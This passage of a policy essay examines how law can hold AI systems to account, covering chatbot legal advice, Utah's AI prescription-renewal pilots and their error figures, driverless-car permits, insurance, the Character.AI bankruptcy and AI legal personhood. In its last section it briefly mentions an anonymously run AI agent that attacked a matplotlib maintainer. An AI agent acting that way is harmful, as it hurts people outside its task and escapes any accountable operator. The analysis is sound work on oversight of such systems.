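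The usual reply is that ChatGPT did more than publish. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the lawyer Eran Kahana draws the line where a system moves from giving general information to reaching a conclusion about one person's legal situation. On that view, ChatGPT crossed that line when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong. Pierga reaches a similar result with a Minnesota test under which a person becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Courts use that test to decide when a lawyer owes someone a duty, so it applies only loosely here, but it explains why a chatbot's answer differs from a page in Dacey's book.

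Nippon also argues that ChatGPT's state of mind is irrelevant, because OpenAI is the defendant and a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that it can know or intend anything. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because a book of forms also helps people without knowing anything. The denial may defeat the legal claims that depend on knowledge or intent. It is a weaker answer to the licensing claim, because licensing rules exist to protect people from bad advice, which does the same damage whether or not its source understood it.

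The judge may never reach that question, because Nippon sued under the Illinois statute that bars unlicensed individuals from practising law. Kalish says the obvious fit is a separate 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services.

Even a win for Nippon would do little for Dela Torre, the person the licensing rules are supposed to protect. On Nippon's account, she dismissed a lawyer who had told her the truth and spent months on a hopeless case, yet any damages would go to the insurer. She could bring her own claim, but would have to prove that the chatbot was defective or that OpenAI was careless.

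Kahana thinks product liability suits the facts better. A court would ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have designed ChatGPT to refuse to draw conclusions about a user's own case. This avoids the question of whether software can practise law, and a ruling would apply to every user. But Dela Torre most needed to hear that the release she had signed barred her claim, and a chatbot built to Kahana's rule could not have told her, because that is a conclusion about her own case. It could only have sent her back to the lawyer she had stopped trusting, and many other users have no lawyer.

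### Bans on posing as a professional

New York legislators have tried to regulate chatbots directly. Senator Gonzalez's bill, S7263, originally covered any substantive advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, and would have let users sue. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is much narrower. A company that runs a chatbot must not knowingly let it impersonate a practitioner, real or fictitious, in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. The professions covered include medicine, pharmacy, nursing, engineering and law.

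The bill would treat the company as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine would be no defence, the opposite of what Texas decided in 1999. The company would not be liable if a user had deliberately got round its safeguards. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day.

In August 2026 Gonzalez introduced S10675, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which keeps nearly all of the earlier version and adds schoolteachers. Both versions have titles about "liability for damages", but neither gives an injured user an express right to sue. Both exempt a developer that only licenses its technology to the company running the chatbot.

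Under the bills, the attorney general would have a case if a chatbot called itself a pharmacist and gave a parent the wrong dose for a child, but probably not if it gave the same dose without claiming to be anyone, because there would be no impersonation. The bills would address false claims of authority, which make people more likely to trust an answer, but most of the harm from bad advice does not depend on such claims.

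California already has a similar rule for healthcare. Since January 2026, the state has banned AI from implying that it holds a health professional's licence, and the professional boards can pursue the companies that develop or deploy AI that does so. This gives a pharmacy board a company to hold accountable, at least when a chatbot is presented as a pharmacist.

### Decisions that only a person may make

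Other laws reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and the decision must take account of the patient's own history. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025. It banned companies from offering therapy by AI, barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, and set fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

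Reserving a decision for a licensed professional keeps a licence at stake, but the professional still has to review the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that pace would satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's approval. SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's own history is therefore more valuable than the doctor's signature, provided regulators check how long the reviews take.

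The law also lets an insurer's software approve a treatment without a doctor's involvement, but not refuse one without it. This is sensible for insurance, because the insurer bears most of the cost of a wrong approval. But Utah has started letting software approve prescriptions, where a wrong approval is often more dangerous than a wrong refusal.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can temporarily suspend state rules for a company. Doctronic wanted its software to renew prescriptions, which only licensed practitioners may do. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

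A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of which are controlled substances. If a case looks complicated, the software must pass it to a doctor.

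Supervision loosens in three phases:

- A doctor approves each of the first 250 renewals before it reaches the pharmacy.
- Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but after the prescription has gone out.
- Doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The first phase originally covered 250 patients in total. The state later changed this to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so good results with allergy tablets can no longer end supervision of blood thinner prescriptions.

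The most important part of the agreement for accountability is a schedule near the end, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals. It also promises not to discipline a doctor who relied on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients keep all their rights to sue.

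The office gives a different impression in its published answers, where it assures patients that a licensed doctor is responsible for every prescription and that the licensing standards for those doctors "are untouched". Under the Doctronic agreement, the division has agreed not to act against a doctor merely for lending their name to a prescription. That promise probably would not cover a doctor who reviewed a renewal carelessly, because reviewing is more than lending a name. In the third phase, however, nobody reviews most renewals. If one of those harms a patient, a court can still award damages, but the named doctor would probably keep their licence.

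That may be fair to the doctor, who could not have caught the error. It would have been more candid to say that no individual's licence backs these prescriptions and that the sanction falls on Doctronic. The office can end the agreement, and with it Doctronic's permission, at any time and for any reason, whereas the Ohio pharmacist who lost his licence could make the board defend its evidence in court.

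### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which judges who is fit to prescribe, found out about the service after it had started. On 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that each renewal calls for a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, points out that the program's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

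The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also reminded the members that such letters should originate in public meetings.

The reply answered the board's worry about the present but not its worry about the later phases. The American College of Physicians also objected to any renewal that a doctor does not review and take responsibility for at the time. Doctronic argues in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the software's questions may be an improvement. This is plausible, but supporting it requires data on how often doctors and the software each make mistakes.

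The board has since gained some influence. It now has a working group that sees new proposals, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

### What the error data show

Doctronic had little evidence on prescription renewals before it started. In its main study, the software's diagnoses matched doctors' in 81% of 500 online consultations, but renewing a prescription is a different task from making a diagnosis. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

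Results from the first five months appeared in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the main figures. In every 1,000 requests, they imply the following:

| What the software did | Requests | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | The first doctor agreed with 655. The first or second doctor agreed with 698 |
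| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | They agreed with 193 and found 87 overly cautious |

That leaves about 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve on the information the software had gathered. They are not necessarily dangerous. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. However, outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses.

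The figures probably make the software look slightly better than it is. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and they may have been prone to automation bias. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first questioned, not the 655 that the first accepted, so a renewal needed just one favourable opinion. But doctors also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed among themselves. The state has begun an independent review.

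If the same error rate continued into the third phase, a 5% to 10% sample would contain only one or two of the 22 doubtful renewals. The state can use sampling to detect that the software is getting worse overall, but sampling does not protect the other 20 patients.

Doctors' review of 250 cases is also a weaker test than it sounds. If the true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

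*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 250 renewals without a dangerous error would still be consistent with a dangerous-error rate as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 without one in the second phase would lower that limit to 0.24%. The second phase would therefore do much more to establish safety, but only after patients already have the drugs.

Utah has since set stricter tests for Legion Health, whose software also renews prescriptions. To advance, the software must agree with doctors in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original agreement listed agreement with doctors as a metric but set no minimum. Doctronic's rate of 91% on first review, or 97% on second, would have been too low to pass Legion's test.

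### First prescriptions

Utah announced three more pilots in the autumn of 2026. All of them could eventually provide care without a human reviewing each decision (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

| Company | What the software may do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First phase, seven months after launch |
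| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne creams for the first time, and renew them | First stage, from autumn 2026 |
| August AI | Renew prescriptions | Not begun by 8 October |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic floor exercise plans | Not begun by 8 October |

Doctronic's first year ended in October, and continuing required a new decision by the state.

Nolla's pilot is the first to let software start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that looks at photographs of the patient's face and chooses from treatments approved in advance. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews the results daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. According to the state's description, two doctors approve each early prescription, and the company can advance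 only with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops. Nolla already claims agreement above 96%, so it could meet the 95% threshold without improving. The safety stops, which block pregnant patients and severe cases among others, are probably harder to satisfy.

The harm from a prescribing error depends more on the drug than on whether the treatment is being started or renewed. A wrong acne cream will usually irritate someone's skin, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Utah's office says it demands more evidence where an error would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that standard, Nolla is a more cautious experiment than Doctronic, even though starting a treatment sounds like a bigger step than renewing one.

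A state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, the law professor who studied doctors' liability for AI, asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has authorised no AI chatbots and has indicated that it will mostly not intervene. For now, the main check on these systems is a small state office, which had about 40 more proposals waiting when it briefed the board.

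Early criticism led Utah to change its rules for participants. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the software and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. Utah now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to have insurance or set money aside.

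### A licence for the system itself

Bressman thinks Utah has in effect given software a medical licence without the tests a doctor would face. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he and his colleagues have argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that AI doing a doctor's work may need something closer to a doctor's licence than to FDA device approval.

Bills in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere would license AI medical services. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. In Congress, David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill leaves it to others to examine and discipline the system, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Utah's slides for the medical board outline a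 fuller scheme, in which the FDA evaluates the system's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division keeps the power to enforce its rules afterwards.

Each part of a doctor's licence needs some adjustment for software. An examination works for people because someone who can answer a few hundred questions about medicine can usually handle cases the exam did not cover. Language models have passed medical and bar examinations for years and still made mistakes that no competent graduate would make, so passing a written test is weaker evidence of their competence. A licensing body would have to test the software on the actual task, using cases the developer has never seen, including rare ones.

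Supervision transfers more easily. A new doctor works under senior colleagues before practising alone, and Utah's phases follow the same pattern. A supervisor can also read every conversation the software has, which no hospital could do with a trainee.

Updates are harder to license because, unlike a doctor who has passed an examination, the model behind a prescription service may be replaced several times a year, and a new version can fail where the old one was reliable. If a state wanted evidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, the formula above would require about 3,000 cases with no dangerous errors. At five minutes each, doctors would spend 250 hours checking every version, or 3,000 hours a year if the developer updated it monthly. A national company could afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

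Most updates could be tested with less work. The developer could run the new version on 3,000 old cases and have doctors review only those where the answer changed. If 2% changed, that would be 60 cases and five hours' work. This would work well for checking a drug against a list of allergies, but less well for an interview, because a new version might ask different questions and the old patient is not there to answer them. The FDA already lets medical device makers get advance approval for a described set of changes, and a state could do the same for routine updates and require a new trial for larger ones.

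Kahana's proposal for legal chatbots is also a kind of licence. An outside body would certify a system before release if it had built-in refusals, kept a record of how it reached its answers, and warned users about gaps in its information on their court or jurisdiction. Developers of certified systems would face less liability. As with the RISE Act, the value of this arrangement depends on whether certification prevents errors or merely documents the system.

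If a state revoked the licence of one version of the software, the developer could release a slightly different one the next day. The licence therefore has to belong to the company, or at least cover all its versions for a task. But then one decision could stop the service for every patient in the state. If a single system handled a third of a state's prescription renewals, suspending it could leave many people without medicine, so a board might hesitate even after serious errors. A state could reduce the problem by requiring each company to have doctors ready to take over, though that would use up some of the savings.

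### Driverless cars

Regulators have the most experience with this problem in driving. A Californian who runs a red light gets a fine and a point on their record, and can lose their licence if they get four points in a year. A driverless car has no driver to give points to. Instead, the company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy its cars, and another from a second agency to carry paying passengers.

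For years, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a minor traffic rule. In September 2025, for example, San Bruno police stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The DMV can use the notice to investigate the company or restrict its permit, but the notice is not itself a fine.

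Simply giving the company penalty points would not work. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and commits one offence every 500,000 miles. At one point per offence, it would collect 200 points a year, enough to disqualify 50 drivers. A person who drove equally well, at 12,500 miles a year, would get one point every 40 years. The DMV has to judge the rate of offences and notice when many share a cause.

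The California DMV's heaviest sanction is to suspend the permit, as it did to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited safety and said Cruise had misrepresented what happened, because the company had not at first told officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. It never restarted its driverless taxi business, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

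Concealment seems to have hurt Cruise more than the crash did, and to have hurt many of the lawyers who cited fake cases more than the citations did. The threat of suspension should still strongly deter companies, because one with billions of dollars invested in a business that depends on a single permit has more to lose than a driver does.

The safety evidence for driverless cars is unusually good for a task that AI has taken over. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The company's later figures, for 96 million miles up to June 2025, show 91% fewer of these crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo produced both comparisons, but companies must report their crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data.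 Deaths are too rare to compare with the same confidence. American drivers kill somebody roughly once in 80 million miles, and by the formula used above for prescriptions, driverless cars would have to travel about 240 million miles without a death to show that they do better.

A good average safety record can hide a repeated error. In the school year that began in August 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo updated the software and recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the school district reported more violations after the update. A human driver with that record would have lost their licence. But if Texas had taken all of Waymo's cars off the road, many passengers would have gone back to human drivers, who, according to Waymo's figures, injure people about five times as often.

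California's new rules let the DMV impose penalties between a warning and a ban, by limiting the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Such a restriction would have suited Austin, where the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo declined, and the district could not force it to comply.

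## Insurance, compensation funds and AI systems with their own assets

Suspending a permit can stop a dangerous system, but it does not compensate people the system has already hurt. To collect damages, they need a defendant who is liable and able to pay. Several proposals would set the money aside beforehand, so victims would not have to find a blameworthy person or hope the company survives.

### When the company cannot pay

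A company is judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages a court would award. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that being judgment-proof affects how companies behave as well as what victims receive.

Suppose a company with $2 million in assets sells software that recommends drug doses. Each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw will injure many patients and do $50 million of harm. A $100,000 test would halve that chance and so prevent $250,000 of harm on average. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so under strict liability the test saves it only

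0.005 × $2 million = $10,000.

The company skips the test. Negligence law gives it a slightly stronger incentive to test than strict liability does, because a company that had tested properly would owe nothing even if the flaw appeared. Testing would then save it $20,000, which is still too little. The company would need assets of $10 million before it tested under negligence law, and $20 million under strict liability.

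The company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Insurance for the full $50 million would cost at least $500,000 a year, because that is the average annual harm without the test, but it would save the owners an average of only $20,000 a year. The companies least able to pay victims are therefore the least likely to buy insurance.

### What happened at Character.AI

The chatbot company Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Megan Garcia had sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. The company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Garcia's case ended in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon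 to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The parties have not announced the settlement amounts. Google, which had rehired the company's founders, was also sued and joined the settlements, so these families had a second defendant with plenty of money.

According to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI went bankrupt because of high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had spent $56.1 million on computing since January, so it might well have failed even if nobody had sued.

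People with unsettled claims are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, and anyone it has injured joins the creditors who are paid after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it examined about how the company would treat the lawsuits. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) still listed private suits among the company's problems in December.

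The Character.AI bankruptcy sale may not raise enough to pay every creditor. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its announcement of the auction result, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform and a $20 million bid from Disney for a licence and some other assets. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, so the two bids bring in $44.7 million in cash before legal fees. The company may have other money, since it reported assets of $50 million to $100 million. If $30 million were left for unsecured creditors owed $75 million, a family with a $1 million claim would get $400,000.

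In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI told creditors that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the claims would not follow the chatbots to their new owner. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had signed a contract in November that required a court finding that it was not liable for users' earlier conversations with the chatbots. The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

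Selling a bankrupt business this way is sensible because buyers would offer less if they might inherit unknown lawsuits, and the creditors, including victims, would share a smaller sum. But the product can then continue while the people it harmed can seek compensation only from what remains of the old company, any insurance it has, and other defendants such as Google. The people who ran the company had also left. Its founders were back at Google, and the chief executive hired in 2025 to improve its reputation on safety had joined Disney the month before the bankruptcy.

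### How an insurer can discipline its client

Suppose the law required the dosing company to insure against the full $50 million. If the insurer can see whether the company tests its software, then, ignoring the insurer's own costs, it can charge $500,000 a year without the test and $250,000 with it. The company would spend $100,000 on the test to save $250,000 in premiums. It would also choose to test if it could pay for all the harm itself.

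If the insurer cannot see whether the company tests its software, the premium is the same either way. The company then has no financial reason to test, because the insurer pays for everything. Insurance protects victims whether or not the insurer monitors testing, but it makes the software safer only if the insurer does.

An insurer has several ways to do this. For the hospital's infusion software, it could:

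- raise the premium after wrong bags, or lower it after good test results;
- make the hospital pay the first part of each claim, called the deductible;
- exclude concentrated saline until the developer has tested the software on it;
- audit a sample of bags every month;
- require a barcode check, and notice of every update, as conditions of cover.

Insurers already do some of this for computer security. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes newer cyber insurers that scan a customer's systems as a hacker would and keep scanning after they sell the policy. One threatens to double the premium of customers who insist on installing software that hackers often breach.

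Exclusions and conditions can also hurt victims. If the hospital turns off the barcode check and the insurer refuses to pay, the patient loses cover because of the hospital's carelessness. In many countries, compulsory car insurance rules require the insurer to pay the injured person anyway and let it recover the money from its customer.

Pricing AI risks is hard because insurers have few past claims to use. Suppose an insurer covers 300 AI systems for a year and receives no claims. By the formula used earlier for prescription renewals, the yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as 1%. The right premium for a $10 million policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $100,000. The insurer could wait for more data, but developers may replace the models before it has enough.

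Shared flaws are a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.5% chance a year of a $1 million claim. As with the 1,000 workers in the earlier example, the average cost is the same whether the errors come separately or all at once. In this case it is $5 million a year. But if all the hospitals use the same software, one flaw could hit them together and cost $1 billion in a single year, so the insurer needs access to that much money every year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, that adds $50 million a year, or $50,000 per hospital, to the $5,000 each hospital has in expected claims.

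An insurer can avoid most of that expense by limiting what it will pay, but then the bad year falls on the victims.

### What insurers offer now

Some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general business liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

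These exclusions can cause a business to lose cover when it replaces a person with AI. Suppose a shop's employee tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. An ordinary liability policy would usually pay. If the shop's chatbot gives the same advice and the policy has Verisk's broad exclusion, the insurer can refuse to pay. The exclusions are optional, so their existence does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

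Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate would not trigger a payout. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada rested on one wrong answer, so an airline with this kind of policy might have had to pay him itself.

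AIUC, an American start-up, ties its insurance to an audit against a safety standard it helped write. This creates a conflict of interest, since a company that sells policies may want clients to pass. But whoever carries the risk loses money if the standard is too lax, unlike an ordinary certifier, whose only income is the client's fee.

Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Software cannot hold a policy, so the insurer presumably covers Doctronic's liability for what the software decides. Doctronic does not appear to have published the policy, and little is known about its limit, its exclusions or what the insurer checks.

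The coverage limit matters most. American doctors commonly carry $1 million of cover per claim and $3 million per year. If Doctronic had the same limits and a flaw in how its software handled blood thinners caused 30 patients $500,000 of harm each, the policy would pay $3 million of the $15 million total. A limit adequate for one doctor could be far too low for software that treats patients across a whole state.

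### Three ways to secure the money

Legislators could require companies to insure against AI errors, could create a fund that pays victims, or could make AI systems hold their own money. These designs would replace different parts of what sanctions do to a worker.

| Job of a sanction | Compulsory insurance | No-fault fund | AI system with its own assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the victim | Up to the policy limit | At rates the fund sets | Up to what the system holds |
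| Deterring errors | If premiums follow safety | If the levy follows safety | If somebody would miss the money |
| Removing whoever made the error | The insurer can refuse cover | No | A court can seize the system's funds |
| Explaining the error | Mainly to the insurer | If the fund investigates | Only if a person must answer for the system |
| Bearing the blame | No | No | In name only |

### Compulsory insurance

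Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with few assets. These services are popular with people who cannot afford a lawyer and are also badly placed to sue when the advice is wrong. Under the proposal, they would claim directly from the insurer, which would check that the policy covers that kind of error and then pay. Cover would begin with simple errors, such as missed deadlines, and expand as insurers collected data. Having a lawyer review everything instead would raise the price and make help unaffordable for these people again.

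In one example from Amir and colleagues, an AI error gets a user's $5,000 small claim dismissed. The insurer pays the user $5,000, and the company pays a $1,000 deductible. The deductible alone is a weak incentive because the company bears only a fifth of the loss. Amir and colleagues therefore also want premiums to rise with the error rate and insurers to monitor the software continuously.

If the user had a weak case, paying the full $5,000 would leave them better off than if the software had met the deadline. Insurers would therefore have to estimate what each case was worth, which brings back some of the legal argument the scheme is meant to avoid.

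The cost depends heavily on how reliable the software is. Suppose each case is worth $5,000. If errors cause one case in 1,000 to fail, claims cost $5 per case. If they cause one in 100 to fail, claims cost $50 per case. A service that charges $10 could perhaps cover the first amount but not the second, so the requirement would drive unreliable services out of the market. It could also drive out a service that was imperfect but better than having no help.

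Amir and colleagues consider a legal mandate to insure but leave open whether it would be desirable. They also consider other routes. Companies might insure because they expect lawsuits or want to win customers' trust, and states could require them to disclose whether they are insured. Shavell's argument supports a mandate, because the companies with the fewest assets have the least reason to insure and may not care much about future lawsuits.

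Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured when an insured car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was to blame, such as the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to work out whether a sensor, a map or the software failed.

Compulsory insurance also gives insurers some of the power of a licensing board, because a company that nobody will insure has to stop operating. But the insurer is protecting its own money, so it may tolerate frequent small errors that rarely lead to claims, and it may drop a safe company because it cannot price the risk. Neither the company nor the public gets a hearing. The victim may also receive compensation without an explanation, since the insurer can keep what it learns confidential.

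### A no-fault fund

The usual model for a no-fault fund is the American vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market. Its money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people apply to a federal court and do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official table and appeared within the listed time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

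Many countries have a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured drivers. A similar fund for infusion software could collect a small levy on every bag and pay the family once it was clear that the software had approved the wrong bag, even if the developer had gone bankrupt or nobody could identify it.

The fund would still need proof of causation. The vaccine table works because there are few vaccines and doctors have studied their side effects for decades. A wrong bag of saline would be easy to list, but it would be hard to list a chatbot's vague reassurance that led someone to delay seeing a doctor. Payments may also be low. The vaccine programme normally pays $250,000 for a death, compared with the $7 million settlement in Cleveland.

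The fund's greatest weakness is deterrence. Suppose one developer's software passes 10 wrong bags in every 100,000, another's passes 50, and each error costs the fund $20,000. Errors then cost the fund $2 a bag for the first developer and $10 for the second. If both sell equally well and pay the same levy, the levy must be $6 a bag to cover these costs, so the safer developer subsidises the more dangerous one by $4 a bag. The fund could charge each developer according to its record, but it would need the same error data as an insurer.

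New Zealand has had a no-fault compensation scheme for injuries since 1974, and injured people mostly cannot sue for compensation. A patient can still complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and refer a practitioner for possible discipline. An AI compensation fund could likewise work alongside a body that questions developers and publishes its findings. Without such a body, developers would be protected from lawsuits and would not have to explain their errors to anyone.

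### AI systems as legal persons

Legal personhood would let an AI system own money, sign contracts and be sued, as a company can. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Parliament rejected it in 2020.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea in a more limited form. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so an AI system could be sued without having a vote or being conscious. Its main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, so anyone it then harms has nobody to sue.

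Because a ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies, maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself when it causes damage. If nobody comes forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with ships works better for the funds than for the software. A ship is valuable and unique, whereas software may have been copied, and an old model may be worth little at auction. Shipowners usually get an arrested ship released by providing a guarantee of payment. An AI system could similarly post a bond before it starts work.

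The main objection to treating AI systems as legal persons is that owners would use them to avoid liability. The dosing company could register its software as a separate person with $10,000 in its account and collect the profits. If the software then caused $50 million in harm, the patients could claim the $10,000 but not the owners' money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned of this in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Companies already use subsidiaries this way, but courts can sometimes make the owners pay if a subsidiary exists only to avoid debts.

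Defenders of personhood reply that the law could require the AI person to hold enough capital. With $50 million, it could pay every patient, and owners who stood to lose that money would have a strong reason to test the software. The law would also have to stop the owners from withdrawing the money before injuries came to light, which can take years.

The reply is right about compensation, but the capital is expensive. If investors again want an extra 5% a year, holding $50 million costs $2.5 million annually, ten times the average harm from the tested software. An insurer that covers many unrelated risks can use the same capital for all of them. Shavell later found that minimum asset rules can keep useful companies out of business for this reason. A lower requirement would be cheaper, but the owners would again be shielded from paying for any harm above it unless the law kept them liable.

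An owner who can supply $50 million can be held liable directly, without the software becoming a legal person. Personhood therefore adds most when no owner can be found. Seizing an ownerless agent's funds would remove it, much as dismissal removes a worker, because it could no longer pay for its servers. Whether seizure would also deter the agent depends on how it was built, and the victim would have nobody to explain the harm.

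None of this works unless a court can identify the agent. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering agents with a trusted authority or giving them cryptographic identities. But the person who anonymously ran the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer would have had little reason to register it or post a bond. Payment and hosting companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents, though that would not stop an agent that runs on its operator's own computer.
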